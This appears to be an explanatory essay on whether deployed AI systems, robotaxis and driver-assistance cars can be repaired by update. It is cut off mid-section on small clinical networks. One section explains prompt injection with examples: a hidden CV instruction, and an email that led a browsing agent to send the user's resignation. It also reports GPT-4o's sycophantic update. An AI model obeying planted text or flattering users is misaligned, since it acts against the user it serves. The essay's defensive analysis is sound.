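# Repairing deployed AI systems by update, and the ethics of testing them on the public

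## How learned systems are released and updated

Companies that build learned systems, such as chatbots and automated cars, often release them with faults they know of or expect, then correct the faults by update. An update is any change to a system after its release, such as a retrained model or a new limit on where a car may drive. Software firms have long worked this way, and the stakes are small when the product is a word processor. But a faulty car, or a faulty chatbot that troubled people confide in, may harm someone before the company corrects it. In the case of a car, that could be a pedestrian who never agreed to the risk.

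OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, releases systems in stages and uses what happens in public to improve the next version, a policy it calls iterative deployment. The blogger thezvi quotes the company's reasoning in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI used to picture the arrival of human-level AI as one sudden step, and it held back an early model, GPT-2, for fear of malicious use. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems and believes the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. It adds that this approach gives society time to adapt and lets people benefit from the systems. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and Tesla, which sells cars that can steer themselves under a driver's supervision, follow a similar practice. Both keep updating the software wirelessly ("over the air") long after the cars are on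 the road.

### Training in place of written instructions

A programmer writes the instructions in a conventional program. If the program has to stop a car at a red light, there is a line of code for that, and a programmer can look for the line and rewrite it if the behaviour is wrong.

A learned system has no such line. Engineers start from a neural network, which is a very long formula containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers, the weights. They feed it an example, say a photograph of a junction or the first half of a sentence, and compare its output with the output they wanted. The size of the mismatch is the loss, L. A training program then works out, for each weight w, whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the loss, and moves the weight a small step that way:

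w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η sets the size of the step. After a great many such steps the network gives good outputs on examples like those in its training, and usually on many others. Nobody has written a rule for red lights. Whatever does the work of such a rule lies spread across weights that serve other purposes too, and engineers find it hard to read off.

Chatbots go through several rounds of training. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025) quotes an account in which OpenAI takes a pretrained base model and trains it further on examples of ideal responses. Willison counts five major updates to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, by May 2025. An engineer who wants to correct a trained behaviour can change the examples or the scoring and train the model again, but this also changes weights that other behaviours depend on.

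### The layers an update can change

An AI product usually includes more than the model's weights. Before each conversation, a chatbot also receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions in ordinary language that the user normally does not see. Separate filters may screen inputs and outputs.

OpenAI worked on several of these layers at once in the spring of 2025. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes how an update of 25 April made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive acts. The first fix changed only the prompt. Willison, in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, compared the two versions and found that the old one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference. On 28 April OpenAI began to withdraw the update and return users to an earlier version. In *Sycophancy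 in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also promised to change its training methods, work further on the prompts and add more guardrails. Unlike a rollback, a new prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the old tendency may return if someone removes the prompt or a user finds a way round it.

Driving software combines trained components with rules that engineers write by hand, and the two can interact badly. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes an example. Waymo's cars already had features that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes computed that it was in the bus's way and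 drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. This kind of failure, in a case that the system handled correctly before an update, is called a regression. Waymo's correction prioritized staying stopped for the bus over getting out of its way. The company does not disclose which of these components its engineers trained and which they wrote, though a written rule can express an order of priority like this one.

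The layers below the driving software are the maps, on which a company can mark a road as closed, and the operating domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system is meant to work. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down, and drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo responded the same day with weather controls and map changes that kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding. It was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May. The changes it had made by then were a restriction, an update that avoids a failure by no longer letting the system operate where the failure occurs. A repair would remove the whole class of failure and keep the function, so that the cars could drive in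 wet weather and stop for deep water.

Software updates cannot replace hardware, so a promise to supply by later download what a product lacks at sale can fail. Tesla sold a software package called Full Self-Driving for up to $15,000 on the promise that the car would eventually drive without supervision. In April 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors that cars with the Hardware 3 computer, which the company installed between 2019 and early 2023, could not do this (Quartz, 2026). One obstacle is memory bandwidth, which is eight times greater in the next generation of the computer. About 4 million cars would need new computers and cameras. Musk spoke of building small factories to do the work because service centres would be too slow, but he gave no date for them.

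### Who controls the update

Waymo owns every car it operates, so it can update them without a customer's consent or a visit to a garage. It applied the flood restriction to all 3,791 affected vehicles within the day. New software takes longer, even for a company that owns its fleet. Waymo decided on the school-bus correction on 30 October 2025 and told NHTSA that it released the update in stages between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives a similar timetable for cars that had driven into construction zones on freeways. Waymo restricted freeway driving on 19 May 2026, began installing new software on 16 June, and started returning to freeways on 25 June. A fleet owner can therefore restrict its cars within hours, but an attempted repair takes weeks, and further repairs may be needed. If Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the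 Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, is right, another recall in November took the cars off the freeways again.

The maker and the owner of a private car share control over its software updates, but the maker has more. According to *Software Updates*, a page of Tesla's Model S manual, the company decides how, when and where to send updates, and does not send them on request. Owners can ask to receive updates earlier or later, and can either start the installation themselves or set the car to install updates automatically at night. The car cannot move during installation. Owners who delay an update keep the old software, but lose warranty cover for any harm that results. They cannot return to an earlier version once they have installed an update.

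A hosted chatbot runs on the company's own computers, and users get whichever version the company is serving. OpenAI could therefore begin to undo its April 2025 update three days after releasing it. A faulty update reaches users just as fast as a fix, and OpenAI said 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

Some developers publish a model's weights as a file that anyone can download. The developer can later release a better version but cannot recall the old one. Existing copies keep working on machines that the developer cannot see and whose owners have no duty to install the new version. Whoever runs a copy controls the prompt and the filters, and may leave them out. Anyone with enough computing power can also train the weights further, including in ways the developer tried to prevent. Before release, the developer therefore has to deal with any fault it is not willing to leave in circulation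 permanently.

### Driver assistance and automated driving

Driver assistance steers and brakes while a human driver must supervise and remains responsible. NHTSA (2022) classes such systems as Level 2 on the scale of the engineering body SAE International. Tesla's Autopilot, which combines automatic steering with cruise control that follows the traffic, is one example. An automated driving system drives without a supervising human. Waymo's robotaxis use such a system and have nobody behind the wheel, though remote staff can assist a car.

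When a robotaxi drives into a flooded lane, only the system has failed, but when a car on Autopilot hits a parked fire engine, both the software and the driver who was supposed to be watching have missed the obstacle. NHTSA investigated Autopilot for more than two years and found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers appeared to play a role. It concluded in *EA22002 Close Resume* that, in certain circumstances, the controls and warnings were insufficient for a system that needs constant human supervision. An update that addresses this finding has to change how drivers behave, whether by warning them, monitoring them or preventing Autopilot from engaging. Better steering might make the problem worse if it leads drivers to pay less attention.

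A robotaxi company sets the operating domain, and its dispatch and driving software keep the cars inside it. Tesla drivers, by contrast, could switch on Autopilot away from highways, outside the conditions it was meant for, which was one of the problems Tesla undertook to address.

### Recalls, over-the-air recalls and recall queries

In US vehicle law, a recall is the formal notice and correction of a safety defect. According to NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls*, a manufacturer that finds such a defect must notify the agency, owners and dealers and remedy it free of charge, while NHTSA monitors the campaign. The legal term "remedy" covers whatever correction the manufacturer files, whether a repair or a restriction, so a completed recall does not necessarily mean that anyone has repaired the fault.

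In *Over-the-air updates and regulatory recalls*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith treats the two as overlapping categories. In his view, an update is a recall if it addresses an unreasonable risk, however easy the fix. Many people associate the word "recall" with a trip to the dealer, and Tesla's admirers have long objected to its use for corrections that arrive by download. Smith says these "virtual" recalls have a large practical advantage, since close to 100 per cent of the affected cars are likely to receive the correction. They also leave manufacturers less time to think. A manufacturer may have to decide within seconds whether to disable a feature, run it in a reduced mode or leave it on until a fix is ready, and then how much to test the fix.

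NHTSA had taken the same view of the law in 2021. That August it opened an investigation into Autopilot after a series of collisions with parked emergency vehicles. *Safety officials want to know why Tesla didn't issue a recall* (Morris, 2021) reports 12 such collisions. In late September Tesla sent out an update that improved the detection of emergency lights in the dark, but it did not file a recall notice. On 12 October, NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla that any manufacturer whose over-the-air update mitigates a defect posing an unreasonable risk to safety must also file a recall notice. The notice is due within five working days of when the manufacturer knew, or should have known, of the defect. The agency asked whether Tesla meant to file one and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds. It also asked Tesla to assess, for each crash, whether the update would have changed the outcome.

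The rule stops manufacturers from silently correcting dangerous faults, and it is why there is a public record of such faults in cars. Vehicle law does not cover chatbots, and OpenAI's posts on GPT-4o are the company's own account. However, Smith notes that a manufacturer need not recall a car to make a reasonably safe system safer. That leaves room to describe a correction as an improvement.

In a recall query, NHTSA investigates whether a recall remedy worked or whether the recall covered enough vehicles. The agency gives itself eight months to complete one, according to its *Resources Related to Investigations and Recalls*. It opened one on Autopilot in April 2024, four months after Tesla recalled some 2 million cars over weak controls on driver misuse. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes in cars that already had the remedy, and a part of the remedy that owners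 had to opt into and drivers could readily reverse. NHTSA also wanted to know why Tesla sent out other, apparently related updates outside the recall. At this stage, the agency usually defers to the manufacturer's choice of remedy and cannot impose a different one without a hearing, according to the law firm Honigman's *Part III Navigating NHTSA*.

The law firm also says that owners' complaints usually trigger a query. A robotaxi has no owner other than the company that runs it, so the evidence has to come from the company's own monitoring, the police or people in the street. Such evidence can still be enough. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that in 2026 NHTSA opened a query into Waymo's school-bus recall.

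### Whether repair works, and whether the exposure is permissible

The practice of releasing now and correcting later raises two questions: whether updates do repair the faults, and whether a company may expose people to the faults in the meantime. "In the meantime" already assumes a favourable answer about repair. Suppose that a fault causes harm at a rate r per mile in the conditions that bring it out, that a fleet drives m miles a month in those conditions, and that each attempted repair takes t months and succeeds with probability p. If the attempts are independent and the fleet keeps driving, the expected harm before the fault is gone is

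r × m × t / p.

The exposure lasts t months when p = 1 and four times as long on average when p = 1/4, and the average grows without limit as p approaches zero. Restricting the service reduces m instead, which can bring the harm close to zero without any repair, but the service then does less. The formula leaves out regressions, which would add new faults.

Whether it is acceptable to deploy a system depends only partly on whether it can be repaired. A driving system that nobody can repair might still be acceptable if it injures fewer people than the drivers it replaces. And even a perfect repair doesn't help the people hurt before it, who may have had no say in the system's release and may not have benefited from the system.

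## What a design flaw is and when an update can remove it

A design flaw is a fault that comes from what the makers designed a system to do, or how they designed it to work, rather than from a mistake in carrying out the design. A fault is a design flaw if the system would still fail had the programmers made no errors, the factory fitted every part correctly, and the engineers collected all the training examples the plan called for.

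### Design flaws and their neighbours

A programmer who types "less than" where the design calls for "greater than" has made a coding slip. The design was sound, and correcting the line makes the program follow it.

A gap in the training data is harder to classify, because it can be a mistake in execution or a flaw in the design. Suppose a driving system was trained on too few examples of horse-drawn carts to recognize one. If the engineers meant to include carts and forgot, the mistake was in execution. They can collect pictures of carts and retrain the system, at some risk of disrupting its other behaviour. But if the plan assumed that engineers could gather examples of everything a car might meet, the flaw is in the design, and the same problem will recur with the next unfamiliar object.

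A wrong objective or specification is always a design flaw under this definition, because even perfect execution produces the wrong behavior. Waymo's school-bus fault of 2025 looks like one, because the software sometimes ranked getting out of a bus's way above staying stopped for it. Such a flaw can be easy to correct once noticed, because engineers can rewrite a priority. In a structural flaw, the goal is right, but the system is built in a way that gives it no reliable means of reaching that goal. These flaws tend to be harder to correct.

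A hardware limit is not necessarily a fault. A camera that works poorly in the dark is good enough for a car that drives only by day. The limit becomes part of a design flaw when the design requires the component to do something it cannot. For example, Tesla sold a promise of unsupervised driving for cars whose computers turned out to be too weak for it.

The origin of a fault does not determine whether an update can remove it. A bad solder joint is a manufacturing error that no update can fix, but new software can fix some design flaws.

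### A test for what an update can do

An update repairs a flaw if it removes the class of failures the flaw causes and the system still performs the function its makers released it for. A flaw is beyond an update if no change that the update channel can carry would meet both conditions.

All three terms must be defined in advance, or the test becomes too easy to pass or fail. U depends on the product. The operator of a hosted chatbot can replace nearly everything, including the whole model, whereas the maker of a car already on the road can send new software and maps but can't add cameras. If F is too narrow, such as "this exact sentence fools the chatbot", every patch counts as a repair. If it is as broad as "the car crashes", no patch does. K can also shrink without anyone announcing it, which makes the test easier to pass, because a car that is never driven has no collisions.

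A restriction gives up part of K to avoid F. A warning leaves both F and K unchanged and relies on a person to prevent the harm. The warning works only if that person notices it, understands it and acts in time, and the maker has to test separately whether people do. Many real updates combine the three.

Strictly, removing F means that it never happens again. Engineers usually accept a rate that the function can tolerate, which is reasonable when failures happen by chance. The same rate may be too high when someone is trying to cause the failure, because attackers can keep trying. If an attack works once in 100 attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 300 of them has a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

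### Prompt injection

A language model has to read a user's email to summarize it, and the email may contain instructions. In prompt injection, someone plants text in material that the model is supposed to treat as data, and the model follows that text as an instruction. For example, a job applicant might hide a line in a CV instructing the recruiter's software to approve the applicant for an interview.

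The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published this example on 8 December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, its technical director for platforms research. The article begins with SQL injection, an older fault that looks similar to prompt injection. SQL is a language in which programs query databases. A carelessly written website builds its query by inserting a visitor's text directly into a command, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a name can make the database run it, and perhaps read or alter everything stored there. Programmers can fix this with a parameterized query, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database engine never interprets that text as a command, whatever it contains. The fix is possible because running a command and handling a value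 are different operations inside the engine, so the boundary between them can be enforced.

Language models have no such boundary. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the stranger's email all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model computes which token is likely to come next. Nothing built into that computation separates instructions from data. Developers can train the model to favour instructions over data, label the data, or screen it for suspicious phrases. In David C's view, these measures add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks, so they make attacks harder without ruling them out. Prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

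Security engineers call a component a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into using powers that the outsider lacks. David C regards a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", so developers have to plan for it being confused. He advises them to give it few powers, monitor what it does, and not use a language model for the job if the remaining risk is still too high.

The argument is weakest when it infers from the missing boundary that the problem is permanent. Neural networks learn many distinctions that nobody built into them, and a model might learn to tell orders from data so well that attacks hardly ever work. David C leaves room for this by writing that a full remedy "may never" come. The argument does show that nobody can currently guarantee the boundary the way a database engine does. The record of defences so far is also discouraging. According to SC Media's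 *Operating inside the lethal trifecta*, Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, and human attackers had a bypass rate of 100 per cent.

Two weeks after the NCSC article, OpenAI said much the same about ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with an agent mode in which the model reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. In *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), OpenAI calls the problem "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams. To find attacks, OpenAI trained a second model to play the attacker. This model drafts an injection, tries it on a simulated copy of the agent, receives a trace of the agent's reasoning and actions, and revises the draft, repeating the cycle several times. One injection it found was an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office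 reply.

OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks and sent the new version to all Atlas users. That update was an improvement but not a repair as defined here. The failure class is planted text taking control of the agent, and the training covers only the attacks that OpenAI found and perhaps many similar ones. OpenAI expects adversaries to adapt. It gives no attack success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders cannot judge how much the class shrank. It also advises users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, which is a restriction, and to check its confirmation requests carefully, which is a warning.

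By March 2026 OpenAI was putting more weight on limiting the damage. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack that worked half the time in testing and reads like ordinary office correspondence, with a plausible background and a claim of authority. Filters that sort inputs into malicious and harmless usually miss such messages because they would have to detect a lie, often without knowing the context. OpenAI now compares the agent to a customer-service worker whose employer caps refunds because some callers will deceive the worker. One of OpenAI's safeguards, Safe Url, is meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. The system then either asks the user for confirmation or blocks the transmission.

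The comparison with human victims of fraud is imperfect. An employee who gets a suspicious request in the boss's name can ask the boss in person, but a language model receives the boss's words and the swindler's through the same input. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security project OWASP, called prompt injection an unsolved architectural problem, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*. His reason was that no reliable mechanism enforces different privileges for different parts of the token sequence.

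Limiting a system's privileges can protect it even when the model fails to recognize an attack. The developer Simon Willison has pointed out that it is dangerous to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Meta's "Rule of Two" allows an agent at most two of these in any session that runs without human approval. If an agent reads strangers' emails and the user's files but cannot send anything, an attacker can confuse it and still not receive the files. A more elaborate design, Google DeepMind's CaMeL, lets the model propose actions, while an ordinary program applies fixed rules to determine whether to carry them out.

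These restrictions make agents less useful, because people want agents that can read their data, take in outside information and act on both. SC Media describes pilot projects that failed because the agents were too constrained to be effective, and notes that no mainstream agent software had adopted CaMeL. The restrictions also don't stop every attack. Fogel cites research in which attacks worked with only two of the three properties present, and cases in which a list of pre-approved commands helped the attacker because it already included the commands the attack needed.

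Most of these designs are therefore restrictions. When a job doesn't need all of a system's powers, removing an unneeded one doesn't impair the work, and for the harms that depended on that power, the change amounts to a repair. Restrictions can't remove every flaw, however. The recruiter's software may need no access to email or the web, but its whole output is a judgement of the CV, and hidden text can corrupt that judgement even if the software has no other powers.

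Prompt injection is a design flaw because it would remain even if the present design were executed perfectly. As of mid-2026, no update can remove it from general-purpose agents. OpenAI could replace the model behind Atlas at short notice, but no one knows how to build one that dependably separates instructions from data.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Software can sometimes mend a design flaw. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous model and mounted them higher and further forward. This would have made the control column feel lighter than regulations allow in some manoeuvres, such as the approach to a stall. Boeing compensated with MCAS, a flight-control software function that moves the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. It pushes the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, gets too high.

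According to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), a false reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor could activate MCAS. If the pilot countered it with the trim switch and then released the switch, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabilizer further, regardless of its current position, until the pilots could not hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. An earlier repair had left one of the aircraft's sensors miscalibrated.

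The certified design allowed MCAS to activate repeatedly, so even flawless programming would have produced this behaviour. By contrast, another fault in the aircraft was an implementation error. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to display a message when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the display software showed it only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge.

On 7 November 2018 the FAA ordered crews to follow a revised procedure if the stabilizer moved by itself. It had concluded that an average crew could cope, because the crew on the same aircraft's previous flight had met the same failure and landed safely. The FAA meant the order as an interim measure and told Boeing to address the software. Four months later, before any new software was in service, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed and killed all 157 people on board. The FAA grounded the model on 13 March 2019.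 It later required that safe flight after a stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out a procedure.

The new software compares the two sensors. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. MCAS can act only once each time the angle of attack rises, and it must stop while the pilots still have enough control through the column. Boeing could not delete MCAS because the aircraft would not meet the handling rules without it, but FAA test flights confirmed that the aircraft could continue and land safely after MCAS was switched off. The change was a repair because airlines could still use the aircraft to carry passengers as before.

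Several conditions made it possible to fix MCAS with an update, and most of them don't hold for prompt injection. Investigators could trace the failure to particular rules, which engineers could read and rewrite. The aircraft already had a second sensor that could provide the information MCAS needed. When the sensors disagreed, the aircraft could safely fly without MCAS.

The grounding gave Boeing and the FAA 20 months in which no passengers flew on the old software. More than 40 FAA staff worked full-time on the review, and the agency counts over 60,000 hours of its own work and more than 4,000 hours of company flight and simulator tests. The FAA made every finding on the MCAS changes itself instead of delegating any to Boeing. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the agency also had an independent team of specialists evaluate the redesign before it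 decided.

During a test flight of the new software, a warning light came on because the two flight-control computers were using different input data, so Boeing revised the software again. A review of the whole stabilizer system found another possible failure, which was extremely unlikely but dangerous if the pilots reacted slowly. Boeing added a monitor that lets each computer check the other's commands.

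Software was only part of the remedy. Boeing revised the pilots' checklists, pilots had to complete new training, and airlines had to test the sensors on each aircraft. The review also found that some of the stabilizer wiring lacked the required physical separation, and mechanics had to reroute it in 12 areas, which no software update could have done. The FAA published its favourable verdict on the day it let the aircraft return, so the verdict was based on analysis and tests, not years of service, and the FAA had certified the original design too. Even so, the case is a clear counterexample to the claim that software cannot fix a design flaw. It is less encouraging for learned systems, in which engineers may find no written rule to correct.

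### A car that cannot see where its driver is looking

Driver assistance depends on a driver who watches the road. If the car cannot detect whether the driver is watching, its design is flawed, even if the factory built it correctly. Tesla's Autopilot relied on the steering wheel to check, sending alerts when it detected no torque from the driver's hands, a method that experts describe as ineffective, according to Fortune (2023). A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone.

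If a car has only the wheel sensor, and an attentive driver and a distracted one hold the wheel in the same way, the sensor gives the same reading for both. Any program that works from that reading will warn both drivers or neither, and an update can change the program but not the reading. In practice, the two drivers may hold the wheel a little differently, and software could look for that difference, or prompt the driver and time the response. These indirect signs help somewhat, but they do not show where the driver is looking.

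According to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, some cars in the December 2023 Autopilot recall have no cabin camera, but they too were to receive a software remedy. The remedy adds controls and alerts and does not disable Autosteer, the automatic steering. In the cars without a camera, the extra alerts count as warnings. Tesla could also have sent a restriction by switching Autosteer off. A repair would need a camera or another sensor that tracks the driver's eyes or head, which a software update cannot add.

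Other cars in the same recall do have a camera. The Star's *Tesla's recall of two million vehicles to fix its Autopilot system* (2023) cites Tesla's release notes, according to which a camera above the mirror can now determine whether the driver is paying attention. An update that uses a previously idle camera could repair the flaw, at least by day. Philip Koopman, who studies automated vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said that Tesla's cameras see poorly at night, unlike those in General Motors' and Ford's monitoring systems. An update may therefore fix the same flaw in one car but not in another. For the cars without a camera, engineers know what would work and rival firms already sell it, but Tesla cannot send it by download. With prompt injection, developers can send an update but don't know what would work.

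Some critics thought that the recall had addressed the wrong failure. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quotes Michael Brooks, the director of the Center for Auto Safety, who asked why Teslas on Autopilot were not detecting and responding to emergency scenes. Whoever defines the failure class largely decides what counts as a repair. If the failure class is "the driver stops watching", better monitoring is the natural remedy. But if it is "the car drives into a parked fire engine", even perfect monitoring leaves the car's fault uncorrected and relies on the driver to catch it.

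### Whether "design flaw" only means "not fixed yet"

A sceptic may object that people call a fault a design flaw only until somebody finds a fix. SQL injection might seem to support this. David C recounts that researchers described it in the 1990s, that attacks peaked around 2010, and that after a decade of break-ins and leaks it is now rare on websites. Prompt injection could follow the same course.

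The definition does not depend on whether anyone has fixed the fault, though. MCAS's reliance on one sensor was a design flaw in 2018, and calling it one is still correct now that Boeing has removed it. The missing disagreement message was a slip even while it went uncorrected.

The objection is stronger against the phrase "beyond an update", which claims that no software fix exists. Such claims have often failed when someone cleverer found one, so how far to trust them depends on the evidence. For the car without a camera, the argument from identical readings covers every possible program, so a fix requires new hardware. The case against a full remedy for prompt injection is good but weaker. It rests on how present language models process text and on the failure of the defences tried so far, and a model that reliably kept orders apart from data would refute it. If the only evidence were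 a string of failed patches, we could say only that nobody had succeeded yet. This was true of SQL injection in its worst years, when database engines could already keep commands and values apart but website owners were slow to use that ability.

Any claim that an update can or cannot fix a flaw should therefore include a date and reasons. A company that releases a faulty system and promises to correct it later is claiming that a suitable change exists and that it can deliver it. It should be able to name the failure class, the kind of change it plans and the channel it will use to deliver it.

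## What happens when a trained model is repaired

Boeing's engineers could repair the 737 MAX's software by rewriting its faulty rules. A trained network has no such rules, so some people conclude that nobody can repair one in the same sense. *Why your boss isn't worried about AI* (2025), an essay for readers without a technical background, makes this argument. Its author thinks the public has learned from long experience that programmers can fix a bug, given enough time and money. The author accepts this for ordinary software but considers it badly wrong for systems such as ChatGPT.

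The argument rests on four premises:

- Bad behaviour in a trained model usually comes from the training data, not from a mistake in the code.
- Nobody can trace a particular failure to its cause, partly because the data is too vast to inspect. One popular collection of web text would take a person about 85,000 years to read.
- Fixes do not add up as they do in software. After retraining, developers know only that the model behaves well on the inputs they tried, and a slightly different input may bring the failure back.
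- Developers cannot specify a model's behaviour in advance and then train a model that keeps to the specification, except on narrow points that they can test.

If all four hold, a promise to patch a trained model later is worth much less than the same promise about a word processor.

Some faults in trained models come from the training program rather than the data. The people who write these programs make ordinary mistakes, such as choosing the wrong loss function or too large a step size. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) tests tools that look for such mistakes on a collection of faulty models, some with planted faults and others with faults from real projects. The best specialized tool found 31 per cent of the known faults on average, or 61 per cent when the researchers also accepted other changes that would have worked as well. GPT-4 found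 91 per cent. A developer can correct such a fault in the code, much like a software bug, but the model needs more training before the correction has any effect. If the data is at fault, even a flawless training program can produce a faulty model, and engineers then have to change the trained network itself.

### Three ways to repair a network

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) sorts repair methods by how much of the network they treat as faulty. Researchers in this field use "repair" loosely, and they count a method as repair even if it corrects only a tenth of a network's errors.

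Model-level repair retrains the whole network, or trains it further, on selected data. The HUDD method, for example, groups the images the network got wrong by how it processed them internally, then picks similar images for retraining. DeepRepair learns what such images have in common visually and generates more training images in that style.

Layer-level repair changes one layer of a network or adds to the network's structure. REASSURE, for example, computes a small patch network and attaches it to the original. The patch is meant to act only on inputs close to a failing one.

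Neuron-level repair is the method closest to debugging. It looks for the weights that contribute more to the failures than to the correct answers, then searches for better values for them without changing the rest. If this worked well, it would be strong evidence against the premise that nobody can trace a failure to its cause.

### Counting fixes and regressions

A repair can correct some answers and spoil others, so two numbers are needed to describe it. The repair rate is the share of previously wrong inputs that the network gets right afterwards. The negative flip rate is the share of all inputs that it got right before the repair and gets wrong afterwards, which makes it a measure of regressions. (The formula that You and colleagues print for the repair rate divides by all inputs. Their results only make sense as a share of the wrong ones, since they report a rate above 70 per cent for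 a network that was already 97.9 per cent accurate.)

Suppose a network classifies 1,000 test images and gets 900 right. Engineers repair it and run the same images again:

| | Right after the repair | Wrong after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 886 | 14 |
| Wrong before | 15 | 85 |

The repair rate is 15 out of 100, or 15 per cent. The negative flip rate is 14 out of 1,000, or 1.4 per cent. Accuracy has risen from 90 to 90.1 per cent, so a report that gave only accuracy would suggest that almost nothing had happened, when 29 answers had changed. In general, if A is the accuracy before the repair,

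change in accuracy = repair rate × (1 − A) − negative flip rate.

A better network has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to lose. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) scores updated language models the same way, subtracting answers lost from answers gained, because accuracy before and after an update cannot show how many correct answers were lost.

The losses matter even when the gains outweigh them. You et al. give the example of doctors who have learned where a diagnostic system tends to go wrong. If an update moves the errors elsewhere, the doctors will trust the system in cases where it has just become unreliable.

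### Sixteen repair methods on image classifiers

You and colleagues ran 16 repair methods on five sets of images, ranging from handwritten digits to ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories of object. The networks had between 8 and 249 layers. The team kept separate images for repairing, for choosing the best repaired version and for the final test, because some earlier evaluations had let test images leak into the repair. It ran each method three times on each dataset and found these averages:

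| Level of repair | Methods | Relative change in accuracy | Repair rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6 | +0.17% | 14.82% | 1.94% |
| Layer | 2 | −0.50% | 5.99% | 0.94% |
| Neuron | 8 | −1.01% | 7.32% | 1.72% |

Repairs at every level left most errors uncorrected. The neuron-level methods, which should disturb the network least, reduced accuracy the most. You et al. suggest that neurons work together, so changing a few of them disrupts the rest and fits the network too closely to the failures used in the repair. They did not test this explanation separately, but the result casts some doubt on the idea that a model can be repaired by finding a fault in a few weights and removing it.

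By the formula above, a repair with the model-level averages does more good than harm only if the network starts out wrong on at least 13 per cent of inputs (1.94 divided by 14.82). This threshold is rough because the averages mix very different datasets, but it suggests that such repairs suit mediocre networks better than the good ones a driving system should have before release.

Methods that changed the network more corrected more errors but also introduced more new ones. Editable Training corrected 36 per cent of the errors but had a negative flip rate of 12 per cent. GenMuNN caused almost no regressions because it fixed nothing on four of the five datasets. In only 11 of 63 combinations of method and dataset did a repair correct more than 5 per cent of the errors without lowering accuracy, and 10 of those 11 were model-level. The success rate would be lower still if it included five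 other combinations, which the researchers classed as corrupted because the network lost more than 10 per cent of its accuracy.

Results were worse on the larger networks. The Apricot method corrected over 70 per cent of the 8-layer digit reader's errors and raised its accuracy. On a 69-layer network it corrected less than 3 per cent of errors and lowered accuracy slightly, and it damaged the 249-layer ImageNet network so badly that the result was useless. Size may not be the only reason, because the larger networks also had harder tasks.

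The team also measured robustness, meaning whether the network still gives the right answer after a small change to the image, and fairness, meaning whether it treats groups such as people of different races alike. HUDD raised accuracy on most datasets but made the network less robust on all of them. 3M-DNN, a layer-level method, worsened a measure of unfairness on photographs of faces by 44 per cent. INNER, a neuron-level method, improved the same measure by 34 per cent but was among the worst for regressions. No method was strong at fixing errors and improved accuracy while also preserving robustness, fairness and earlier correct behaviour.

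One remedy did reduce the side effects while keeping accuracy fairly high. The researchers combined the repaired network's answers with those of the old one, for instance by averaging their confidence. The operator then has to run two networks, and You and colleagues concede that the method does not fix the cause of the side effects.

These results support the premise that fixes do not simply accumulate. However, the networks were all image classifiers, not large language models, so the figures should not be applied to chatbots.

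### A network small enough to check

The best evidence against the essay comes from much smaller networks. Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, trained networks to screen requests for radiotherapy plans for head and neck cancer. Each network received eight numbers, mostly doses and volumes, and had to send the request to a physicist if any of four written rules applied, and to automated planning otherwise. The main networks had only 433 adjustable numbers.

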